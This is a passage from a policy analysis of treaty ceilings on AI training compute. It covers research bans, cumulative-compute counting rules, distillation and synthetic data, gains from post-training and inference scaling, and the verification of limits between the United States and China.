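| Fixed number | Inspectors, who count only FLOP | The count | None, but the permitted capability rises |
| Revision by a technical body (Scher and colleagues) | The body's testers, subject to two vetoes | Whether the evidence justifies a change | Certainty about future limits |
| Formula using measured efficiency | Statisticians who estimate g | Benchmarks, model families and methods | A limit that officials can check for themselves |
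| Line that follows the frontier | Whoever collects totals for the largest runs | Undisclosed and secret runs | A limit that doesn't depend on other developers |

### Banning the research

The MIRI draft deals with the drift mainly through research restrictions meant to keep g close to 1. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training across scattered sites, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which is prohibited. States must not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

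Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays lawful as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities. That boundary would cause trouble, because a more efficient way to train a model of medical scans might turn out to work on text too. The draft asks states to set up secure channels for reporting such accidental discoveries, much as governments handle leaks of classified information.

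Scher and colleagues say they don't like restricting research, but they give three reasons to do it. Steady progress would slowly make the ceiling ineffective, and a sudden advance like the transformer could do so with little warning. Some approach other than today's neural networks might also need so little computing that a limit on FLOP would hardly affect it. Their closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. The American government could apply that rule to a field it had largely created in secret, whereas AI companies and universities have already spread the relevant skills widely.

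The approved list of methods connects the research ban to the ceiling. A secret team that found a better algorithm couldn't use it on a large monitored cluster without showing it to the inspectors who check training code against the list. The team would have to find an unmonitored cluster or keep its runs below 10^22. The list would limit lawful runs to roughly the efficiency developers had reached when the agreement began, which is the efficiency MIRI assumed when it chose its number.

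Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 possible measures for checking that people have stopped doing restricted research. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, he favours automated code review and checks for new methods in any training on monitored chips. Inspectors could also test new models for gains that the declared compute and methods don't explain. Such gains would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation, because nobody can yet predict well how capable a model should be.

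Research can leave very little physical evidence. Scher cites work by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. The MIRI draft would not require developers to report a cluster or a run of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team needs more chips to learn which of its ideas will work at larger scale.

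People may also obey a ban on frontier research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because few companies would invest in a crime and few researchers would risk prison. He calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a cut to 10 per cent would reduce a yearly gain of 3x to about 1.12x, and a hundredfold gain would take 42 years instead of 4.2. But the first tenth of research effort may well produce more than a tenth of the results. If progress varied with the square root of effort, the yearly gain would be about 1.4x and the hundredfold gain would take 13 years. Even then, a ban that some researchers broke would do more to preserve a ceiling of 10^24 than any plausible choice of starting number.

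### Whether algorithms can improve without more compute

A ceiling would need less help from a research ban if algorithmic progress itself depended on growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues explore that possibility with a standard economic model of how people find new ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the compute developers use for experiments, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. A positive β means each further percentage gain is harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so halving the growth rate of E also halves the growth rate of A.

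In their model, if OpenAI's spending on compute slowed as the company had projected, AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The evidence supports only part of this. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the researchers found a good fit between training compute and time horizons, which rise regularly as compute increases. That test covers the benefit of larger training runs with fixed algorithms. The researchers also assume that the discovery of new algorithms is limited by experiments, which the test doesn't show. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

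If the assumption is right, a training ceiling would still limit the wrong quantity. It would cap C, the compute in one run, while efficiency, A, depends on E, the compute spent on experiments. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3.5x, efficiency accounts for ln 3.5 / (ln 5 + ln 3.5), or about 44 per cent, of the growth in effective compute. A treaty that stopped the growth of training runs but let companies keep expanding their experiments would leave that 44 per cent of the growth in place.

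Freezing experiments would slow efficiency gains much more. If E stayed constant and β were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage. A hundredfold gain would then take 79 years, compared with less than four at a steady 3.5x a year. The MIRI draft might come close to freezing experiments, because its chip controls would restrict many of them as well as large training runs.

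*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests the same, since innovations that help only at large scale would be less useful to developers who had to stay small. Ho and colleagues (2024) also found that larger models and datasets explained 60 to 95 per cent of past improvement in text prediction, and better algorithms only 5 to 40 per cent. But those gains came when compute was growing very fast, so they don't show how quickly algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing.

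Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued that software could advance rapidly on fixed hardware. The argument starts from AI systems that can do AI research themselves. When they make algorithms more efficient, the same chips can run more of them, or better ones. Research effort then rises even though nobody adds a chip. In the equation above, this means replacing E with something that grows in proportion to A, which gives

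dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+λ)

The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, progress continues for a while but fades.

Past growth gives a rough estimate of λ/β, which depends on what counts as research effort. If experimental compute was the input and grew 5x a year while efficiency grew 3.5x, the ratio is ln 3.5 / ln 5, or about 0.8, and progress on fixed hardware would fade. If researchers' labour was the input and doubled each year, the ratio is ln 3.5 / ln 2, or about 1.8, and progress would accelerate. The growth rate of labour is an assumption, but the contrast between the two cases is the main point of disagreement. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that treating compute as the only input rules out this kind of acceleration, and that their forecasts would fail if it began.

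A research ban would also be harder to enforce in that case, because interviews, job records and the fear of prison only work on people. Scher points out that a secret project today needs both experts and chips, but once AI systems can do the research, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. If the parties signed before then, inspectors could look for the researchers as well as the hardware.

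## What counts as one training run

A treaty that capped "any training run" at 10^24 FLOP would need to define a run. Developers often train a model, stop, and later continue from the same weights with new data. If each restart counted as a new run, a developer could keep adding to a model's total training compute without ever breaking the limit.

### Where a run begins and ends

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings. The definition covers many kinds of work, but it has no rule for when one process ends and another begins. Article IV lets the technical body pause a run and later allow it to proceed, so a pause that the body orders doesn't end the run. It is unclear whether a developer's own six-month break would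 end it.

Inspectors could settle such cases one at a time, refusing to approve a developer's extension if it looked like the rest of an earlier run. But a state then couldn't tell in advance whether its plan was lawful.

Miotti's treaty text limits AI systems rather than training runs, and measures them by "the compute required to develop" them, so it covers a model that a developer builds in several stages. However, "required" could mean the compute the developer used or the least anyone would have needed, and the second figure falls as algorithms improve.

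The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should apply the EU AI Act, also use the model as the basic unit. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same company, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. A treaty with this definition wouldn't have to specify when a run ends, because compute would be added to the total for as long as the company kept training the model.

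The treaty would also have to specify when a developer must declare its total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify EU regulators when they commit resources to pre-training. They add that the law should state more clearly how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. Under a ceiling, developers planning runs just below the limit would face the same uncertainty.

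### One example under three rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 6.7 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ceiling. The company then extends the training three times, each time with another 6.7 trillion tokens of new data. Training the finished model has taken 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, almost as much as DeepSeek-V3.

The amount of computation is the same as for a single run on nearly 27 trillion tokens. The result might be slightly worse, because developers usually shrink the adjustments to the parameters gradually towards the end of a run and have to make those adjustments larger again to continue. Most of the benefit should still carry over.

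| Counting rule | The three extensions | Largest lawful total for one model | Records that inspectors need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per run | All lawful | None | The current run |
| Cumulative over the model's whole ancestry | The first must stop after a quarter of its planned compute | 10^24 FLOP | Every earlier stage, whoever carried it out |
| Cumulative over any twelve months | Lawful if the company waits a year between stages | Rises by 10^24 FLOP a year | The past year |

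If compute is counted per run, a developer can take a model past the ceiling by extending its training over several runs, each below the ceiling. The MIRI draft counts this way, although its separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would cover these extensions if it applies to new models as well as old ones. Even then, 24 extensions of 10^23 FLOP each would add 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to the model's total, if the inspectors approved them all.

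Counting the compute used across a model's whole ancestry preserves the ceiling, but it eventually forbids even trivial updates. Once a model had reached a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the company couldn't train it on another 100 billion tokens of recent news, even though that would add only about 1 per cent to the total. It would have to train a new model from scratch, which many companies could afford by MIRI's figure of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the same update could mean repeating a billion-dollar run, so the rule suits a low ceiling better than a high one.

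Heim and Koessler see no empirical basis for requirements that depend on cumulative compute. Fine-tuning runs are usually small, but they mention one exception, a robotics model called Swift, which used about twice as much compute for fine-tuning as for pre-training. Their objection is reasonable for brief fine-tuning, but it is weak here because each extension is the same kind of training as the first stage.

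A twelve-month window would permit routine updates, and inspectors would need only recent records. But the ceiling would then limit only how fast training compute accumulates, so the company could reach 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP three years after the first stage.

How much this matters depends on algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved threefold a year and each stage counted at the efficiency of its time, the four stages would be worth

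8 × 10^23 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) = 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP

in base-year terms. A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP in the last year would already be worth 2.7 × 10^25, so the window would have given away little. If the research ban worked and efficiency stayed constant, the extended model would embody 3.2 times as much effective compute as any new one. A window therefore costs most in the case where the rest of the treaty is working.

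### When small changes start to count

A strict cumulative rule would apply to everyone who adapts an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. They object to such a rule because regulators couldn't track so many small changes, and because it would also count fine-tuning that makes models behave better.

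They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the compute used for the original training, either in one step or in total. The figure comes from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. To be confident that a model has improved, the authors want its loss to fall by 2 per cent, which takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4 per cent more. This is a test for a detectable improvement in text prediction, not for danger. Under a ceiling it would also leave some slack. A model trained with exactly 10^24 FLOP could lawfully reach 1.15 × 10^24.

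The rule would count all three extensions in the example, since the first alone adds 100 per cent. Pistillo and Villalobos write that the rule would make models first trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP subject to the American reporting threshold of 10^26. This appears to be a mistake, because adding 15 per cent to such a model's training compute gives only about 1.7 × 10^25.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations. A treaty with the same design would ignore every extension in the example, because the model starts below the ceiling.

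Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models in the systemic-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently large enough to qualify.

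The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, and it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small ones. But a relative limit loosens as the model grows, which is a drawback for a ceiling. Suppose a different company carries out each extension in the example. The first extension uses as much compute as the original training, and the second uses half of the model's total so far. The third uses exactly a third of the total by then. A company becomes the provider only if it uses more than a third, so the one that produces the largest model in the chain wouldn't become its provider.

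Regulators could instead ask whether the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) considers comparing the capabilities or individual answers of the original and modified models, as well as using compute and data as proxies. Comparing behaviour comes closer to what regulators want to know, but they can do it only after the training that a ceiling is supposed to prevent.

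### What belongs in the total

A cumulative rule also has to specify which compute counts toward a model's total. The Commission tells companies that they should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and what to exclude.

**Reused and merged weights.** Developers can average the weights of several models, or add parameters to a trained model and continue training it. The Commission counts the compute used to produce the earlier weights. If a treaty did not, a developer could start from an existing model and have its weights count as zero compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expanding a smaller model saves 20 to 76 per cent of the training compute, so a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one of 1.25 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

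Including earlier compute in a model's total can count the same training twice. If a developer merges two lightly adapted versions of a model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a simple sum gives at least 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, although the shared training happened only once. A treaty would need to count each common ancestor once and obtain reliable records from every company in the development chain.

**Distillation.** The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger "parent" model toward the distilled model's total. If a treaty did the same, lawful models could learn from any exempt model, including those far above the ceiling. If it counted the parent's training in full, any model that learned from Llama 3.1 405B would have 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP added to its total and be unlawful, however small it was. Counting the parent's training would also be hard to do consistently, since so much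 public text now comes from AI models.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a compromise that adjusts the compute count for savings from distillation of up to about tenfold. The savings they cite vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Another model, MiniMA, used one-fiftieth of the compute of the model it learned from. Some of their other examples compare the sizes of the two models rather than the compute needed to reach equal performance. A tenfold adjustment would limit distilled models to 10^23 FLOP of actual training, and a 2.5-fold adjustment would limit them to 4 × 10^23.

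The Commission counts the compute a company uses to generate private training data, even for examples the company throws away. If the company generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

Generating synthetic training data can account for most of the total compute. Suppose a company uses DeepSeek-V3 to generate data for a 20-billion-parameter model, at about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. If it wants a trillion tokens and keeps one in ten, generating them takes 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, while training the model on the tokens it keeps takes only 1.2 × 10^23. Excluding data generation from the ceiling would let the company improve its model with most of the compute uncounted, but including it would use up about three-quarters of a 10^24 FLOP ceiling before training began.

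The Commission leaves out generated data that is publicly accessible, because developers may not be able to tell it from other public data. Under a ceiling, a company could therefore lower its compute count by publishing the data it generated, which would also help its competitors. The MIRI draft doesn't seem to count any compute used to generate data before training, because generating data doesn't change any parameters.

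**Failed and experimental runs.** The Commission excludes experiments whose only contribution is what people learn from them. Counting them would penalise a company for being cautious or unlucky. If a company divided its operations in the same proportions as its spending, and the final run took the 9.6 per cent that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, a budget of 10^24 FLOP that included experiments would leave only about 10^23 for the final run. But excluding experiments lets companies use unlimited compute to search for better methods, unless another part of the treaty restricts it.

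Scher and colleagues include large-scale searches for training settings in their definition of a training run, though their draft doesn't define "large-scale". Forty trials of 10^22 FLOP each would not need approval as separate runs, but they would need it as a single search, because they would total 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

**Number formats.** The table shows how many FLOP a run of 10^24 operations in 32-, 16- or 8-bit arithmetic would count as under each text. Two columns assume that operations are converted between formats in proportion to bit length, a rule that neither draft specifies.

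| Format of the operations | 2023 treaty text, read literally | 2023 treaty text, with conversion | MIRI draft, with conversion | EU guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 0 | 5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 0 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

Excluding operations in shorter number formats would miss most current training, and giving them less weight would in effect raise the ceiling whenever developers switched to shorter formats. The Commission's rule counts every operation equally, which is the simplest approach and probably the best for a treaty.

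### How much simplicity remains

A developer that trains one model from scratch on public data can simply estimate its compute with the 6ND rule and compare the result with the limit. The difficult cases involve old weights, larger models or generated data, and a ceiling would encourage developers to use all three.

The Commission's answers already fill an annex. "Training compute" has a narrower meaning for ordinary models than for those that may pose systemic risk, and the list of exclusions may change as technology develops. Companies may also use estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error, so the first stage of the example, reported at 8 × 10^23 FLOP, could have used 1.04 × 10^24 and broken the ceiling before any extension. The guidelines aren't binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means, but the United States and China would have no such court unless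 they created one.

A treaty could set a short rule that counts every operation on the chips assigned to a model. Inspectors would rarely have to judge what an operation was for, but the count would include work that adds nothing to the model. For example, developers often repeat part of a calculation to save memory, and the Commission excludes the repeated operations. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from about 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, so a run of 10^24 FLOP under the 6-operation formula would count as 1.33 × 10^24 FLOP.

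Counting only useful work would be fairer, but inspectors would have to rely more on the developer's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, American and British regimes all depend on companies' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

A workable compromise would count all training in a model's ancestry once, count operations the same way in every number format, include the compute used to generate private data, and allow a small fixed amount for updates, such as 2 per cent of the ceiling. The rule would be several pages long, but developers could still apply it before they started training. It wouldn't resolve distillation, because it would forbid too much if it counted the parent model's training and permit too much if it didn't. The parties would have to decide separately which existing models new ones may learn from.

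## Capability gained after training

A developer who stops training at exactly 10^24 FLOP can still make the model more capable in two ways. The first is post-training, which can include teaching the model to use tools such as a web browser. The second is using more inference compute on each task, by letting the model reason for longer or by keeping the best of many attempts. Post-training usually takes far less compute than pre-training, and most treaty drafts don't count inference compute. The two methods can also be combined, because a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning can teach a model to make good use of long reasoning.

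### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare these improvements with larger training runs, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the improvement. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to get the same score:

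gain = C′ / C

If a post-training improvement has a gain of 10 on a task, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and then improved does as well on that task as an unimproved model trained with 10^25. If governments had set a ceiling of 10^24 because they thought 10^25 was dangerous for that task, the improvement would eliminate their safety margin.

Davidson and colleagues searched other researchers' results for cases in which a small improved model beat a larger unimproved one; they ran no experiments themselves. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model, called a verifier, chose among them. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken an estimated 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

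Other gains were estimated by interpolation. One team trained its verifier on every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by 8 percentage points. Using about 200 times as much pre-training compute had raised it by 20 points, so the 8-point increase was equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Inference cost, compared with before |
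| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200x |
| Agent program that plans and corrects its code | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80x |
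| Training on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science; over 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |

These figures come from models from 2020 to 2023. The largest are the least reliable, because a huge gain can mean that extra pre-training hardly helps on that benchmark. The method gave a gain of 1.2 million on one maths test, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausible. Researchers also tend to report the benchmarks on which their methods look best.

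The gains probably don't multiply either. If they did, step-by-step reasoning and a verifier would together give a gain of 234, but Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns and had too little data to measure them. Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator helps a model only with arithmetic, whereas ten times as much pre-training helps with nearly everything. Narrow gains can still be dangerous, though. One research group had already connected a language model to laboratory robots that synthesise chemicals.

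### More computing for each answer

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that inference compute threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP runs with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 10^27 in Ord's example. The studies behind the rule put the weight, here 0.7, between 0.5 and 1, so the result could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

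One result that Davidson and colleagues collected fits the rule well. A version of AlphaCode, a programming model, with 300 million parameters generated a million candidate solutions to each problem. It beat a 9-billion-parameter version that generated a thousand candidates per problem and had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Because the smaller model needed less compute per candidate, its total inference compute was only about 33 times as high.

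Using this much compute per answer is practical if the user has only a few important questions. The 20-billion-parameter model from the example of repeated training runs, whose first stage took 8 × 10^23 FLOP, needs about 4 × 10^13 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. Using 10,000 times as much would take 4 × 10^17 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at a tenth of their rated speed would finish in about four minutes, and the MIRI draft doesn't require anyone to register a cluster that small.

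Scaling up inference for every user would be far more expensive. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. Inference scaling is therefore a bigger problem for a treaty concerned with a few dangerous answers, such as a pathogen design, than for one concerned with millions of AI workers.

Ord also qualifies his argument, noting that many inference techniques reach a plateau beyond which more compute doesn't help, and that raising it takes researchers a lot of work. A GPT-4-level model might get no benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. The benefits are greatest in areas such as maths and programming, where answers can be checked, and on tasks that take people a long time. But Ord thought the plateaus were rising quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much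 compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

A treaty's research ban would partly determine how fast the plateaus rose. The MIRI draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes post-training but excludes methods, such as prompting, that don't change a model's parameters. It is therefore unclear whether the draft would let people keep improving the programs that run a model as an agent.

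Developers can also turn a temporary gain from inference into a permanent one. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. It played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves to play better than it could without one. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had favoured, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. After 4.9 million games, the system was rated 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without search, it was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

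Nobody knows how much a similar cycle could improve language models, and Ord lists several ways it could stall. If it worked, the MIRI draft's limits on training would probably apply to it, because the draft's definition of a training run includes iterative self-play.

### Whether the gains skip generations

In 2024, Heim and Koessler accepted that post-training could greatly improve a model, but thought it unlikely to let models "skip multiple generations" of scaling and match others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They expected post-training methods to improve incrementally, and noted that some worked better on larger models.

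GPT-5 was an early test of that prediction, since it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, with probably less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the reasoning methods that developers began using around September 2024. Epoch estimates that these methods cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training. The estimate is rough because the data are limited and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

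If a GPT generation means the earlier hundredfold increase in compute, a tenfold saving is half a generation on a logarithmic scale. Heim and Koessler's prediction has therefore held up so far for post-training alone, but it looks weaker once inference is included. By Ord's rule, using 10,000 times as much inference is equivalent to increasing training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude, or 1.4 generations, on tasks where the model doesn't plateau first.

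Their argument also concerns relative capability. If everybody can use the same post-training methods, the models with the most pre-training should stay ahead, and a trigger threshold will still pick out the right ones to inspect. A ceiling, however, has to limit absolute capability. It fails to do so if a lawful model becomes able to do something dangerous, even if a larger, forbidden model would have done it better.

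A ceiling set anywhere between the training compute totals of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would also have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the better product. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the earlier trend. That is the full amount Aguirre would allow, and OpenAI built GPT-5 with less.

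Epoch AI thought the reasons for the exception were temporary, so it expected OpenAI to return to larger runs. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and didn't have the time, data or spare computing to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public figure for its total training compute to test the prediction against.

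### How far reinforcement learning scales

Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch wrote in 2025 that, with the new post-training methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for these methods tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, after which further growth would be as expensive as any other scaling.

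In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reaches a much lower estimate from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. He finds that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference. In the version posted online as *How well does RL scale*, he combines this with estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference gives the same benefit as a 100-fold increase in training. A gain the size of a GPT generation would then take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. The first large increases were feasible only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning.

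The two estimates have very different implications for MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Suppose a developer starts with about 6 × 10^21 FLOP of post-training, as DeepSeek-V3 had, and increases it 17-fold to reach the limit. On Ord's figures this is worth

17^(1/3) ≈ 2.6

times as much pre-training. If Epoch's description held over the whole range, it would be worth at least 17 times as much.

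Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that Ord has little data on reinforcement learning and that developers have probably learned to do it more efficiently since o1 and o3. It agrees with him that more inference is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already solve, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. If so, post-training raises the plateaus that limit Ord's argument about inference, and a treaty that ignored post-training would lose some of the protection those plateaus give.

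### What a treaty could do about it

A separate limit on post-training would stop only the most compute-intensive kinds. A new model at both of MIRI's limits would have 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10^23 of post-training, the same ten-to-one ratio as in Epoch's illustration. The new methods in that illustration save a factor of ten, so the limit wouldn't obviously prevent such a gain. A tool-use improvement that used 0.1 per cent as much compute as pre-training would take 10^21 FLOP, which is too little to need declaring, and prompts and agent programs need no training.

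The parties could instead leave a safety margin in the main ceiling. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators allow about an order of magnitude for future post-training. That margin would also forbid some models that would never have been dangerous, and it wouldn't cover the 630-fold gain from inference in Ord's example. To offset that gain, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^21, and training GPT-3 took nearly 200 times that much. Better pre-training methods would also use up part of any margin.

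Margins are easier to justify when inspectors can test a model. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available improvements and treating the result as a minimum, because somebody may later find better improvements. They cite Anthropic, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10 per cent of its attempts. Inspectors could test the partly trained models that the MIRI draft lets them examine in the same way.

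Ord considers counting inference compute toward the threshold but sees a serious problem. Unlike training compute, inference compute depends on how each user runs the model, so the same model could be lawful at one time and unlawful at another. He suggests two thresholds instead, with a lower one for models whose post-training prepares them to benefit from a lot of inference. For a ceiling, that might mean allowing up to 10^24 FLOP for ordinary models and 10^22 for reasoning models. The parties would have to define that kind of post-training, and because developers now use it widely, the lower limit could apply to most new models.

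A limit on processing speed, like those in some treaty drafts, would reduce how many difficult tasks a developer could run at once but would do little to restrict any single task. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, a cluster averaging a tenth of its rated speed could each second complete 25 of the 10,000-fold answers described above. To make one such answer take a day, the parties would have to limit a computer to about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.5 per cent of an H100's rated speed. The MIRI draft lets its technical body restrict the speed of chips and the connections between them, but the purpose is to prevent chips that are running old models from being used to train new ones.

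The remaining option is to place duties on whoever runs the models. Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. This is encouraging for domestic law, because a government can require a cloud company to identify its customers and keep records. But these methods work mainly when the provider cooperates and its users aren't very sophisticated. A user can spread a project over many accounts, and a provider can lie about which model it is running. Fine-tuning can also remove restrictions built into the model, although controls on the platform may survive.

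Ansari rates none of the twenty methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is the case an agreement between the United States and China would have to deal with. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person who checked seven agreed exactly on five. Still, the ratings would have to be very wrong for the methods to provide a workable system. Monitoring individual queries would also intrude on users' privacy far more than inspecting training runs does.

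### Older models as starting points

These gains matter most for existing models, because people may legally keep using them and they were trained with far more compute than the ceiling allows. With a tenfold gain, a new model at the ceiling performs like one trained with 10^25 FLOP. If the gain is the same at every size, Llama 3.1 405B performs like a model trained with 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 like one trained with about 5 × 10^27. The existing models may gain even more, since Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more. For example, small versions of the tool-using model in their survey struggled to learn to use tools.

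MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP would block some of these gains. It equals 0.26 per cent of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute and about 0.02 per cent of Grok 4's, so it is strictest for the largest models relative to their training compute. If the compute requirements in the table scaled with the model, fine-tuning Llama to use tools would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP and a verifier would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could approve both. Fine-tuning it on cleaned scientific text would take 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and be unlawful.

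The training-compute limit does not restrict inference. Llama 3.1 405B fits in the memory of 16 H100s at 8-bit precision. At a tenth of their rated speed, those chips could spend 10,000 times the usual inference compute on a 1,000-token answer in about 85 minutes, which allows about 17 such answers a day. Meta released the model shortly before the new reasoning methods appeared, so its performance would probably plateau long before it had used all that compute. Further post-training permitted by the agreement might raise the plateau.

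Ord gives one reason to worry less about such models. If they need a lot of inference to produce good results, anyone who downloads or steals one still has to pay for the computing, so the file itself is worth less. This protects better against hobbyists and small criminal groups than against governments.

Scher and colleagues write that the discovery of a much better way to use fine-tuning or inference would pose a major risk to their draft agreement and could come with little warning. They thought the draft would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but that the growth of inference scaling could weaken it if governments waited.

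A stricter treaty could ban further post-training of models above the ceiling, except for approved safety corrections, and require their owners to run them only in monitored data centres. This would be practical for Grok 4 or GPT-5, whose developers control the main copies, but much harder for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which anyone could have downloaded before the treaty took effect.

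## Whether other states can see that the ceiling is kept

The United States and China would each have little reason to respect a ceiling if they suspected the other of training above it, so each would want to check the other. A lower ceiling would make checking much harder, because breaking it would take fewer chips.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The total for a training run follows from the hardware behind it:

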